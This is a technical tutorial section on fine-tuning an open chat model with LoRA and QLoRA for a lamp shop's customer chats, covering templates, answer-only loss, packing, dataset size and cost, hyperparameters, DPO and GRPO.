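### What a wrong template does

Templates can differ even between models built from the same base model. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models built from Mistral 7B that use different markers, and warns that the wrong markers make performance drastically worse. If the shop trains with another model's template, the adapter learns to answer well after markers it won't see in use, because the software that later runs the model will apply the correct ones.

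A template error can look like poor data or a bad learning rate because, as Raschka points out in *Why prompt templates matter*, a model may still answer simple requests when the prompt format is wrong. Typical signs are answers that repeat the question, visible role markers and ignored system messages.

A missing end-of-turn marker has a more obvious effect. The program that runs the model generates tokens until the marker appears or the output reaches the length limit. A model trained on answers without the marker may finish its reply about lamps, invent the customer's next question, answer it, and continue until it reaches the limit. A chat model may keep some of its earlier tendency to stop, but a model straight from pretraining has no such tendency.

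The end marker can also be lost after the data file has been checked. Training programs fill gaps in a batch with padding tokens and leave them out of the loss. If a program uses the end marker as padding and excludes every copy of that token from the loss, it excludes the real end markers too. Llama 3.1 has a separate padding token, which avoids the problem. Cutting long conversations to a maximum length also removes their last end marker.

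If a script turns the conversation into text and then tokenizes it in a separate step, the tokenizer may add a duplicate start-of-text marker. When the finished model is in use, the prompt must end with the assistant header, or the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. This applies to Llama 3.1, whose format includes the header, even though Hugging Face lists Llama among the models that don't need one.

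### Learning only from the answers

A shop that trains a model on its customer chats wants the model to write like its staff rather than its customers. Most training programs can support this by averaging the loss over only the assistant's tokens. They label all other tokens −100, which excludes them from the loss. This saves little computation because the model still processes those tokens as context. In a conversation with several turns, the loss includes every assistant message. If the model calls software tools, the loss can also include its calls, but not the results.

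The program has to find the answers reliably. In TRL, the setting `assistant_only_loss=True` needs a template that marks the assistant's text. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page, TRL adapts the template automatically for well-known model families. Unsloth's function searches for the markers that open each side's turn, and the user has to supply them. The plain word "assistant" would be a poor marker because a customer may use it.

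Dettmers and colleagues compared training on answers alone with training on both instructions and answers, using a 7-billion-parameter model and four datasets. Training on answers alone gave a higher MMLU score with every dataset, averaging 38.6% compared with 37.5%. They did not measure the effect on chat quality, and they trained their best chat models on whole conversations.

Answer-only training, the usual practice, remains a sensible default for the running example, although a 2025 paper never found it to be the best setting in 15 combinations of model and dataset. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* gave prompts and answers separate weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which makes 35 usable settings. Its result is weaker evidence against answer-only training than it seems, because if all 35 settings were equally good and the best one were decided by chance,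 any particular setting would still have about a 65% probability of never ranking first in the 15 combinations.

### Packing short conversations

Packing saves more time when the conversations vary more in length. For example, four conversations of 900, 500, 350 and 250 tokens fill 3,600 positions when each is padded to 900 tokens, and 1,600 of those positions (44%) are blank. Packed end to end, the same conversations fit into one row of 2,048 positions with 48 blanks.

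TRL's default method sorts the conversations by length, starts with the longest, and puts each one into the fullest row that still has room. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* describes three ways to handle a conversation that is too long for any row:

- `bfd`, the default, discards the excess tokens, which may include the final answer.
- `bfd_split` cuts the conversation into several pieces. Nothing is lost, but the later pieces lack the beginning of the conversation.
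- `wrapped` joins all the data into one stream and cuts it at fixed intervals. This leaves the least padding but breaks many conversations in the middle, which hurts performance.

With conversations of about 500 tokens, few should exceed 2,048, and those that do are easy to list and shorten by hand. Packing also changes how many conversations a given batch size covers. In the running example, an update with four packed sequences covers about 16 conversations, instead of four without packing.

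### The eight datasets of 2023

The QLoRA paper included one of the first broad comparisons of training data for chat models. Dettmers and colleagues trained LLaMA models on eight public datasets and tested them in two ways. MMLU measures exam knowledge. For chat, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a set of questions called the Vicuna benchmark. These are the results at 13 billion parameters:

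| Dataset | Examples | Chat score, % of ChatGPT's | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | 9,846 | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca | 51,942 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 240,670 | 60.5 | 48.1 |
| Chip2 | 210,289 | 59.5 | 41.6 |
| Longform | 23,700 | 53.6 | 43.2 |
| Self-Instruct | 82,612 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| FLAN v2 (subset) | 450,000 | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| No fine-tuning | | | 46.9 |

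OASST1, the smallest dataset, consists of conversations that volunteers wrote in 35 languages. Dettmers and colleagues kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation. Training on these replies gave clearly the best chat results but slightly lowered the MMLU score. Training on FLAN v2, a collection of academic language tasks that resembles MMLU, gave the worst chat results and the highest MMLU score.

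The QLoRA paper concluded that data quality matters far more than dataset size, but the training runs it compared also differed in other ways. The FLAN v2 run took 10,000 steps of 16 examples, so it used at most 160,000 of the dataset's 450,000 examples. The training program also cut answers from FLAN v2 and four other datasets to 128 tokens, while OASST1 conversations could run to 512. Models trained on short answers may well have lost points because the judge favored full ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Longform run allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens and its model still scored only 53.6%.

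A separate test better isolates the effect of dataset size. Training on 50,000, 100,000 or 150,000 examples from three of the large datasets changed the mean MMLU score by less than a point, while the best and worst of the three datasets differed by almost ten points. For the lamp shop, the most useful lesson is probably that examples should look like the task.

### Guanaco and the 99.3% figure

Dettmers and colleagues gave the name Guanaco to the models they fine-tuned on OASST1. The 33-billion-parameter version trained in under 12 hours on a 24 GB consumer card and reached 97.8% of ChatGPT's score. The 65-billion-parameter version trained in 24 hours on a 48 GB professional card and reached 99.3%, the paper's best-known figure.

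The training times are reliable, but the 99.3% figure comes from only 80 prompts. GPT-4 scored both replies in each pair out of ten, and the scores depended on which reply came first. Guanaco 65B scored 96.7% in one order and 101.9% in the other, which average to 99.3%. The confidence interval is ±4.4 percentage points.

GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge of individual replies. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.25, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, though the human raters reached only 0.42 among themselves. GPT-4 rated its own replies much more highly than people did, and it ranked the smallest Guanaco last of eight systems, while people ranked it third. On a larger set of 953 prompts, ChatGPT came out slightly ahead of Guanaco 65B. The evidence supports the claim that a cheap fine-tune could hold a pleasant conversation in 2023, but not that it equaled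 ChatGPT in abilities such as arithmetic, where Guanaco was poor.

### How many examples are enough

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recounts an influential 2023 result, known as LIMA, that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could match more than 50,000 noisy ones. Later experiments support using a small number of examples more than they support choosing them carefully. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters and found no consistent gain in accuracy from increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 20,000. But LIMA's curated examples did no better than random samples of the same size from Alpaca or UltraChat, two model-written datasets.

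Some narrow tasks need even fewer examples. *SFT-TA* (2025) fine-tuned models to find recurring themes in text. Most of the gain came between 100 and 300 examples, and increasing the number to 900 mainly made repeated runs more consistent. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested five models on factual questions without reference documents. Scores peaked at 240 examples, and further examples often lowered them.

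Newer work on business tasks suggests the opposite. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) used customer datasets from the AI company Baseten. Increasing the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 cut the loss on held-out data by about 20% for a leasing task and 8% for a security task, with little difference between models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Replacing repeated passes with new examples also lowered the loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. For example, one pass through 10,000 examples gave a lower loss than two passes through 5,000.

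These findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Harada and colleagues used general benchmarks, where a small sample can be enough because fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already has. O'Neill and colleagues measured loss, or how well a model predicts the answers, on one specialized task, which leaves more to learn. Lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers, although the Qwen3-8B LoRA runs with lower loss in O'Neill and colleagues' study tended to get higher marks from the judge.

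For the running example, 3,000 conversations are therefore plenty for tone or format and a reasonable start for a harder task. If the leasing and security trends extended down to this size, doubling the data would lower the loss by 5% to 13%. The shop can check this on its own data by training on 750, 1,500 and 3,000 conversations and comparing the loss on the same held-out set. Each run costs well under a dollar, so this is cheaper than writing examples it doesn't need.

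It is less clear which examples to pick. Harada and colleagues found that models improved most when trained on datasets to which the base model already gave high probability, and that this probability predicted success better than similarity of subject did. They compared whole datasets, so the finding doesn't justify deleting every hard example from one. It suggests keeping answers close to the model's natural phrasing unless there is a reason to want something else.

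### Where examples come from and what they cost

The time and price figures in this table are rough assumptions: five minutes to write a conversation, 30 seconds to review one, and $20 an hour for the work.

| Source | Cost of 3,000 conversations | Terms to check | Common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records | 25 hours of review, $500 | Privacy law and promises to customers | Private data, outdated answers |
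| Public dataset | Little beyond review | The dataset's license, and the terms of any model that wrote it | Unknown errors, leaked test questions |
| Writing by hand | 250 hours, $5,000 | Contracts with the writers | Slips, too few styles |
| A stronger model | Tens of dollars, plus review | Many providers forbid using output to train competing models | Confident errors, stock phrases, needless refusals |

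Public data is the quickest way to try the process. Unsloth's script for Inkling 2 Mini loads the first 3,000 conversations of the public dataset FineTome-100k, applies the template and trains on the answers only. By default, though, the script runs for only 30 updates of four conversations each, so it trains on just 120 of them.

Material written by people needs checking too. To illustrate Guanaco's weak arithmetic, Dettmers and colleagues prompted it to factorize 1,833. It answered incorrectly that the number is prime, but the correction they gave, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong. That product is 2,193, and the correct factors are 3, 13 and 47.

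Using a stronger model to produce training examples has become routine. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026), Qwen3-32B labeled 200,000 financial headlines to train Qwen3-8B. The smaller model learns the larger model's mistakes as correct answers, so it helps to filter them out. O'Neill and colleagues had a model draft each answer, an evaluator grade it and explain any failure, and the model revise it until it passed. This produces consistent data, but they then scored the trained models by the same standard, so errors the evaluator tends to miss would go uncaught in both the training data and the test.

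The price of generating 3,000 conversations depends on the tokens in and out. Assume a prompt of 1,500 tokens, with instructions, a passage from the shop's policies and a few sample conversations. Unsloth advises having at least ten examples before starting. The output is one conversation of 500 tokens. The total is 4.5 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens:

cost = 4.5 × input price + 1.5 × output price (prices per million tokens)

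API prices differ widely between models. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the bill is $13.50 + $22.50 = $36. If the model also writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each conversation, billed as output, that adds $45. If a grader rejects one conversation in three, the shop has to generate 4,500 to keep 3,000, which raises the generation bill to $54 without the reasoning. Grading adds about $20 more, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens per conversation.

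Running an open-weight model on a rented GPU can be cheaper. At 500 tokens per second, generating 1.5 million tokens takes 50 minutes and costs 77 cents at the hourly rate of 92 cents that Mills quotes. Using a model with a permissive license also avoids most disputes over its output. Either way, paying a person to read all 3,000 results costs more than generating them.

### Checks before training

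Duplicate conversations should be removed before the data is split, because otherwise the same conversation can end up in both the training and test sets.

1. Remove duplicates. Comparing every pair among 3,000 conversations takes about 4.5 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can manage. Besides exact copies, look for pairs that share most of their word sequences, since generated data often repeats one conversation with a different name or product.
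2. Remove private data. Simple patterns find email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers. Names and personal stories need a language model or a human reader, and a local model keeps the records on the premises. An adapter of this size has ample capacity to memorize passages, and nobody can recall it once it has been shared.
3. Look for leaked test questions. Dettmers and colleagues searched for near matches between OASST1 and the Vicuna prompts, then read the closest pairs themselves and found no overlap. Public and generated data need this check most, because the shop doesn't know what went into them.
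4. Hold out a portion. Set aside another 300 conversations that the model never trains on. If the model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way, so a smaller set would miss all but large improvements. Keep all conversations from one customer, or all those generated from one document, on the same side of the split.
5. Inspect the final tokens. Raschka recommends printing several converted examples with every space and line break visible, then confirming that the start and end markers appear once in the right places and that the loss covers each answer and its end marker.

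Someone should also read 50 or 100 random conversations in full. Automatic checks won't detect that a polite, well-formed answer gives last year's return policy. Narrow or careless examples can also change a model's behavior well beyond the task they were meant to teach.

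## Choosing the training method and its settings

The lamp shop already has the answers it wants the model to learn, so it can use ordinary supervised training. Six settings matter most: the adapter's rank, its alpha, the matrices it covers, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Much of the current advice about them comes from *LoRA Without Regret*, which John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines published in September 2025.

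"LoRA Without Regret" compares full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and two public datasets, Tulu 3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. Because LoRA and full fine-tuning need different learning rates, it tests a range of rates in every condition. At the best rate for each, full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA had nearly the same loss curves over a single pass through the data.

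Schulman and colleagues' experiments did not include 4-bit base weights, so they support QLoRA only in combination with tests such as Islam's, in which 4-bit weights lowered scores by less than a point for models with at least 3 billion parameters. In the supervised runs, Schulman and colleagues measured only the loss and did not score the models' own answers.

A later study by O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models and four business datasets, using 5,000 examples from each dataset. Full fine-tuning reached a lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA came close, achieving a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model. In the 220 runs whose answers they graded, a lower loss usually went with better answers when the model, dataset and method were the same.

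In *Practical LoRA Research*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write medical notes and had five AI judges grade the results. LoRA at rank 8 or above did as well as full fine-tuning at every dataset size they tried, from 1,000 to 30,000 examples.

### Rank and capacity

Rank sets how many parameters the adapter has. The running example has 2.6 million at rank 1, 42 million at rank 16 and 168 million at rank 64. When the rank is too low, the loss at first falls as fast as it does at higher ranks, then more slowly. Thinking Machines found no level at which the loss stopped falling.

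The running example is far from this limit by the earlier capacity estimate (1 bit per token of data, 2 bits per adapter parameter). Its rank-16 adapter has more than fifty times the capacity it needs, and even a rank-1 adapter would have more than three times. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a stricter rule of thumb of at least one adapter parameter per answer token in the data. Rank 16 would satisfy that rule for 84,000 conversations of 500 tokens, even if every token belonged to an answer.

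The medical notes allow a rough check of the estimate. Kirkby and O'Neill describe the answers as about 1,000 tokens long, so 30,000 examples contain about 30 million bits at 1 bit per token. In Qwen3-4B, a rank-4 adapter can store 16.5 million bits and a rank-8 adapter 33 million. As the estimate implies, ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at that dataset size, while rank 8 kept up. The agreement may be partly luck. Elsewhere in the article, Kirkby and O'Neill assume that only 200 tokens per example count toward the loss, which would have left rank 4 with plenty of room. Formulaic notes may also contain much less than 1 bit per token.

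Higher ranks can help slightly even when a lower rank seems to have enough capacity. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found that the final loss was 0.006 to 0.010 higher at rank 8 than at rank 64, and 0.003 to 0.006 higher at rank 16. (A loss 0.01 higher means that the model gives the right token about 1% less probability on average.) Rank 32 was within 0.003 of rank 64, and rank 128 brought almost no further gain. They did not grade the answers in these runs, so it is unknown whether a reader would notice these differences.

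Rank 16 is a good starting value for the running example, and 32 is worth trying in a second run if the task proves hard. Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide* recommends the same two ranks. It also warns that too high a rank can cause overfitting, in which the model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new text. The studies above found little sign of this in single-pass runs, where the main drawback of a high rank was a larger adapter.

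### Which matrices to adapt

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices in 2021, and many people copied them. Thinking Machines found that adapting only these matrices slows learning, even on small datasets. The position of the parameters matters as well as their number, since an adapter on the attention matrices alone with about 250 million parameters (rank 256) did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices alone with about 240 million (rank 128).

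They suggest this may be because the layers with the most parameters have the most influence on how a model changes early in fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward matrices hold about four-fifths of the weights in each layer.

Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no gain in these tests, but Dettmers and colleagues did see a gain. Leaving the attention adapters out of the running example would save only about 160 MB, including their gradients and running averages. Adapting all seven matrices is the safer choice, and Unsloth strongly recommends it.

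### Alpha

Alpha scales the adapter's correction by a factor of α/r. Thinking Machines showed that doubling alpha has the same effect as doubling the learning rate of matrix B alone, so the simplest approach is to fix alpha and tune the learning rate.

Alpha matters most when the rank changes. Thinking Machines kept alpha at 32 and found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Unsloth instead recommends setting alpha to the rank or twice the rank, which keeps α/r constant.

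Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out what each rule implies. With a fixed alpha, the best learning rate should not depend on rank. With a constant α/r, it should fall with the square root of the rank:

best learning rate ∝ 1/√r

Raising the rank from 16 to 64 under Unsloth's rule therefore calls for halving the learning rate. The derivation assumes very large matrices and a simplified optimizer, but training runs on Llama-3.2-1B and several other models mostly followed the pattern. Someone who raises the rank and alpha together without lowering the learning rate may see worse results and wrongly blame the rank.

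At rank 16, an alpha of 32 fits both rules. Red Hat uses this combination in its recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card. At rank 64 the rules conflict, and O'Neill and colleagues got a lower loss with an alpha of 32 than with 16 or 64 in all four of their comparisons. But they kept the learning rate at 0.001 throughout, so an alpha of 64 might have done better with a lower learning rate.

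Raschka warns that the same alpha can have different effects in different programs. Unsloth, for example, has an option that divides alpha by √r instead of r. With it on, an alpha of 32 at rank 16 multiplies the correction by 8 instead of 2.

### Learning rate

The learning rate has more influence on the result than any other setting here. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics problems with LoRA at rank 128. This table shows its average accuracy on two tests, for two batch sizes:

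| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.00006 | 15.5% | 11.4% |
| 0.0002 | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| 0.0006 | 18.0% | 19.6% |
| 0.0011 | 11.7% | 20.3% |
| 0.002 | 1.5% | 17.0% |
| 0.0036 | 1.3% | 0.1% |

A learning rate ten times too low cuts accuracy by almost half, and one ten times too high makes the model unusable. The two batch sizes reach nearly the same peak accuracy, but at different learning rates.

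The same experiments give reason to doubt that many proposed improvements to LoRA are better than ordinary LoRA. Lee and colleagues tested nine of them and found that all came within 1 or 2 points of ordinary LoRA once each had its best learning rate. Of 64 earlier papers they examined, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) compared variants with ordinary LoRA on grade-school mathematics. At a learning rate of 0.000001, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% and ordinary LoRA scored 52.8%. At 0.0001, ordinary LoRA scored 75.5%, and the best variant was less than a tenth of a point ahead.

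Thinking Machines fitted a formula to sweeps on 14 models and found that the best learning rate for LoRA was 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 updates, preliminary evidence suggested a ratio of 15, presumably because the adapter learns slowly at first.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) also found that LoRA's best learning rate was ten times full fine-tuning's, in a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. At the rates chosen in advance (0.0002 for LoRA), full fine-tuning scored 2.1 points higher than LoRA. Both rates were four times too high for this task. This lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points, more than the whole gap, but lowered full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. LoRA's learning rate may therefore need more careful tuning than full fine-tuning's on some tasks.

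O'Neill and colleagues report a much larger ratio of 33. Their best LoRA rate was 0.001 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, compared with about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. The rates they tested were about a factor of three apart, so their ratio is imprecise. They also used a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the rate toward zero, while Thinking Machines kept the rate constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant schedule on Qwen3-8B, it worked about as well as the cosine schedule at a rate of 0.0003 but clearly worse at 0.001. A constant schedule might therefore have brought their ratio closer to ten.

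For the running example, 0.0002 is a cautious first learning rate, and Unsloth and Red Hat also recommend it. O'Neill and colleagues used models of the same size and a similar amount of data, and their results suggest that a higher rate may do better. But none of their 16 runs with Llama 3.1 8B at 0.003 improved the model, so 0.001 is close to a rate that failed. Their base weights were also not in 4 bits, unlike QLoRA's, and in one of Islam's comparisons an unsuitable rate reduced QLoRA's performance to chance. The shop can try 0.0002, 0.0005 and 0.001 and keep the adapter with the lowest loss on its held-out conversations.

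### Batch size and gradient accumulation

A larger batch averages the gradient over more conversations, so each update is less noisy, but the same data then gives fewer updates. The running example gets 375 updates with batches of 16 conversations and 47 with batches of 128.

Thinking Machines tested the effect of batch size on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3. LoRA and full fine-tuning both did best with small batches, but LoRA's loss rose more as the batch grew. A higher rank did not help. They suspect that LoRA's matrix product BA is harder to optimize than a full matrix.

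*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, contrary to the conclusion that smaller is always better. Lee and Lee trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 mathematics problems and tried a range of learning rates for each batch size. Batch size alone could change accuracy by more than ten points. The best size stayed about the same for ranks from 32 to 256 and for the 7B and 13B models, but larger datasets allowed larger batches. The running example has only 3,000 conversations, so its batch size should be near the small end. Unsloth recommends 16, and Hugging Face recommends staying below 32 for LoRA.

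Gradient accumulation adds up the gradients of small batches before each update. Processing 16 conversations one at a time this way should give the same update as a batch of 16, without having to fit them all on the card together. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* notes that it is no faster than a real large batch, so it makes sense only when memory is short.

Until October 2024, the updates were often not the same. The loss is an average over tokens, and many trainers took the average within each small batch and then averaged those averages. Suppose one answer has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0:

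correct: (100 × 2.0 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.1

faulty: (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5

The faulty version gives each token of the short answer nine times the weight of each token of the long one. This distorts the gradient in the same way, so the model learns too much from short answers. The error would disappear if all the answers were equally long.

A researcher named Zhaofeng noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it three years later. Daniel and Michael Han, in *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024), traced it to the averaging. They trained the same adapter with an effective batch of 16 but varied how it was split, and the loss curves differed. The finished adapters also differed, and the difference grew with the number of accumulation steps. When they removed the division by token count, the loss curves matched.

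The Han brothers argue that the faulty loss is always too high, but their proof assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss. If the short answer above had the lower loss per token, the faulty loss would be too low.

The fix is to count the answer tokens in all the small batches first, then divide the summed loss by that total. Unsloth released it on October 15, and by October 17 the Hans had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its trainers. The error can return in custom code, because Hugging Face's trainer divides by the number of accumulation steps if a user's own loss function doesn't accept the token count the trainer passes to it.

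### Number of passes

More passes through the data let the model learn more from each example, until it starts to memorize them. The training loss then keeps falling while the loss on held-out conversations rises. With 5,000 examples, O'Neill and colleagues found the lowest held-out loss at about two passes. By eight passes, it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four passes were still worse than one or two.

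However, the graded quality of the answers held steady or rose through eight passes, even as the loss worsened. A model that has memorized its examples can become overconfident, which sharply raises the loss on a few unexpected words without making most answers worse. Longer training also eroded the models' general ability to follow instructions, so these results don't justify eight passes.

Unsloth recommends one to three passes over the training data and says a training loss below 0.2 probably means the model is overfitting. That threshold can be misleading when the data is repetitive. For example, a customer-support model trained by O'Neill and colleagues had a loss of 0.13 to 0.14 on conversations it had never seen. Comparing training loss with held-out loss is more reliable than using any fixed number. If the model has overfitted, Unsloth suggests multiplying the finished adapter's alpha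 by 0.5, which weakens the adapter's effect without retraining.

### Settings for the running example

With two passes over 3,000 conversations and 16 in each update, training takes 3,000 × 2 / 16 = 375 updates.

| Setting | Value | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 16 | Loss falls more slowly than at a higher rank, late in the run | Usually none, apart from a larger adapter |
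| Alpha | 32 | Same as for the learning rate | Same as for the learning rate |
| Matrices | All seven | Slow progress from the start | None |
| Learning rate | 0.0002, then 0.0005 and 0.001 | Loss still falling steadily at the end | Spikes, or a rise after an early drop |
| Conversations per update | 16 | Very jagged curve | Smooth curve that ends too high |
| Passes | 2 | Held-out loss still falling | Held-out loss rising while training loss falls |

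The learning rate should climb from zero over the first 19 updates, or 5% of the run, and then follow a cosine curve down. Unsloth recommends a warmup of 5% to 10%, a weight decay of 0.01, which gently pulls the adapter's weights toward zero, and no dropout, a technique that randomly switches off part of the adapter during training. In the Axolotl file for the running example, only these lines need to change or be added:

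```yaml
lora_alpha: 32
lr_scheduler: cosine
warmup_ratio: 0.05
weight_decay: 0.01
```

With packing, that file already gives roughly 16 conversations per update. The held-out loss should be measured on the 300 conversations set aside earlier, about every 50 updates. A jagged training curve is not a concern if the held-out loss falls, since some batches are harder than others.

### Learning from pairs of answers

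Supervised training needs good answers for the model to copy. If the shop can only tell which of two answers is better, it can use direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For instance, both answers might state the return policy correctly, but the rejected one is curt.

DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference, normally the model as it was at the start. For each answer, the program calculates how much training has changed the logarithm of its probability. Call this change Δ. The loss is:

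L = −ln σ(β × (Δ preferred − Δ rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a given change affects the loss. A common value for β is 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If the preferred answer's log-probability then rises by 2 and the rejected answer's falls by 3, the loss with β = 0.1 drops to −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474.

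In DPO, a first loss far from 0.693 points to a setup error. The loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even as both answers become less likely. The shop should therefore track the two probabilities separately.

With LoRA, the reference model needs almost no extra memory, because the program can switch the adapter off and run the unchanged base model instead of loading a second copy. However, the card must process two answers together. A pair of 500-token conversations is 1,000 tokens, which needs about 7.1 GB by the earlier estimate, before overhead. With gradient checkpointing, a pair takes about 2.7 times as long as one conversation in supervised training, because there are two texts and each also needs a forward pass through the reference model.

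Unsloth recommends a learning rate of 0.000005 for DPO, one-fortieth of the rate it recommends for supervised training. DPO is often most useful after a supervised run, when the model already writes plausible answers and only has to be trained to favor the better ones.

### Learning from rewards

Some tasks have no model answer to copy, but a program can check the result. It can run code against tests, for example, or compare the final number in a calculation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, trains on such rewards:

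1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A program scores each one, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so right answers get 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.
4. The backward pass makes the tokens of answers with positive values more likely and those of answers with negative values less likely.

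If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training therefore needs prompts that the model answers correctly only some of the time. GRPO is a poor fit for teaching the lamp shop's tone of voice, because no simple program can score it.

PPO, an older method, trains an additional network to predict the reward. GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) gives this memory saving as a reason for choosing GRPO on a single rented 48 GB card, but still limits the group to eight answers so that the job fits.

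While the model writes, it stores some numbers for every earlier token, known as the key-value cache. For the running example's model this takes 0.13 MB per token in 16 bits. The table adds the cache for eight answers to the earlier QLoRA estimate, assuming that the program trains on one answer at a time:

| Longest answer | Cache for 8 answers | Model and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.0 GB | 7.1 GB | 8.1 GB |
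| 4,000 tokens | 4.2 GB | 9.9 GB | 14.1 GB |
| 8,000 tokens | 8.4 GB | 13.7 GB | 22.1 GB |

With 30% allowed for overhead, these jobs need cards with 12, 24 and 32 GB. A trainer that clears the cache before the backward pass needs less memory, while one that keeps a separate copy of the model for generating answers needs at least 5.7 GB more. Full fine-tuning is much harder to fit on one card. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, full fine-tuning took more than twice as much memory as LoRA at rank 256.

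Generating the answers usually takes most of the time, because each token depends on the one before. An answer of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 separate passes through the model, whereas training processes all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Each pass reads about 4.7 GB of weights to produce one token for each of the eight answers, which leaves the card's arithmetic units mostly idle. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 GB a second, so eight answers of this length take at least 19 seconds.

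Ordinary code generates answers far more slowly than that limit. At 25 passes per second, a plausible speed without special software, generating the answers would take 160 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for training on them. Programs designed for fast generation, such as vLLM, can remove much of this difference, but the group is still not finished until its longest answer is.

The learning rate also affects training time. In Chen and colleagues' GRPO runs, poorly chosen rates made training take two to four times as long as the best one. Unsloth suggests a rate of 0.000005 for GRPO as well.

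### One bit per answer

GRPO provides very little information per answer. It gives a whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, a single score, whereas supervised training uses every token of a good answer as a training target. A score that only marks the answer right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. At a success rate of 10%, it contains 0.47 bits on average.

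Thinking Machines used this argument to predict that tiny adapters would be enough. They trained on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which provided at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could hold about sixteen times as much. In their experiments, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on these problems and on grade-school mathematics, within the considerable noise of such runs.

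Hugging Face repeated the Thinking Machines comparison with its own SmolLM3-3B. Over 500 updates, a rank-1 adapter earned about the same average reward as full fine-tuning and used much less memory. The learning rate for LoRA was again ten times the rate for full fine-tuning (0.00001 versus 0.000001). The rewards were measured during training, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform on problems it had not trained on.

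*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) goes further, showing that reward training can work with fewer than 10,000 trained parameters. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) argues against using the smallest adapters. It compares ranks 1, 8, 16 and 32 and recommends a moderate rank, because going lower saves negligible memory. The one-bit argument doesn't resolve this disagreement, since an adapter may have room for the information and still learn it slowly.

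In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), GRPO with LoRA worked about equally well across low ranks but collapsed abruptly at high ones. Repeated runs showed the same pattern, and neither larger batches nor larger groups prevented the collapse. The paper attributes it to the form of the updates at high rank. If α/r stays constant, the best learning rate also falls as rank rises, so a lower learning rate is also worth trying if training collapses. For GRPO on a single GPU, rank 16 and a learning rate of 0.000005 to 0.00001 are reasonable starting values.

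## Testing the result, merging the adapter and exporting the model

Training leaves the lamp shop with an 84 MB adapter and a record of the loss, but neither shows whether customers will get better answers.

### Why a low loss proves little

Training loss can fall through memorization alone, and even the loss on held-out conversations can be misleading. During the loss calculation, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct text before it, but in use it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. The loss is also an average over all tokens, although a single token can decide whether an answer is right.

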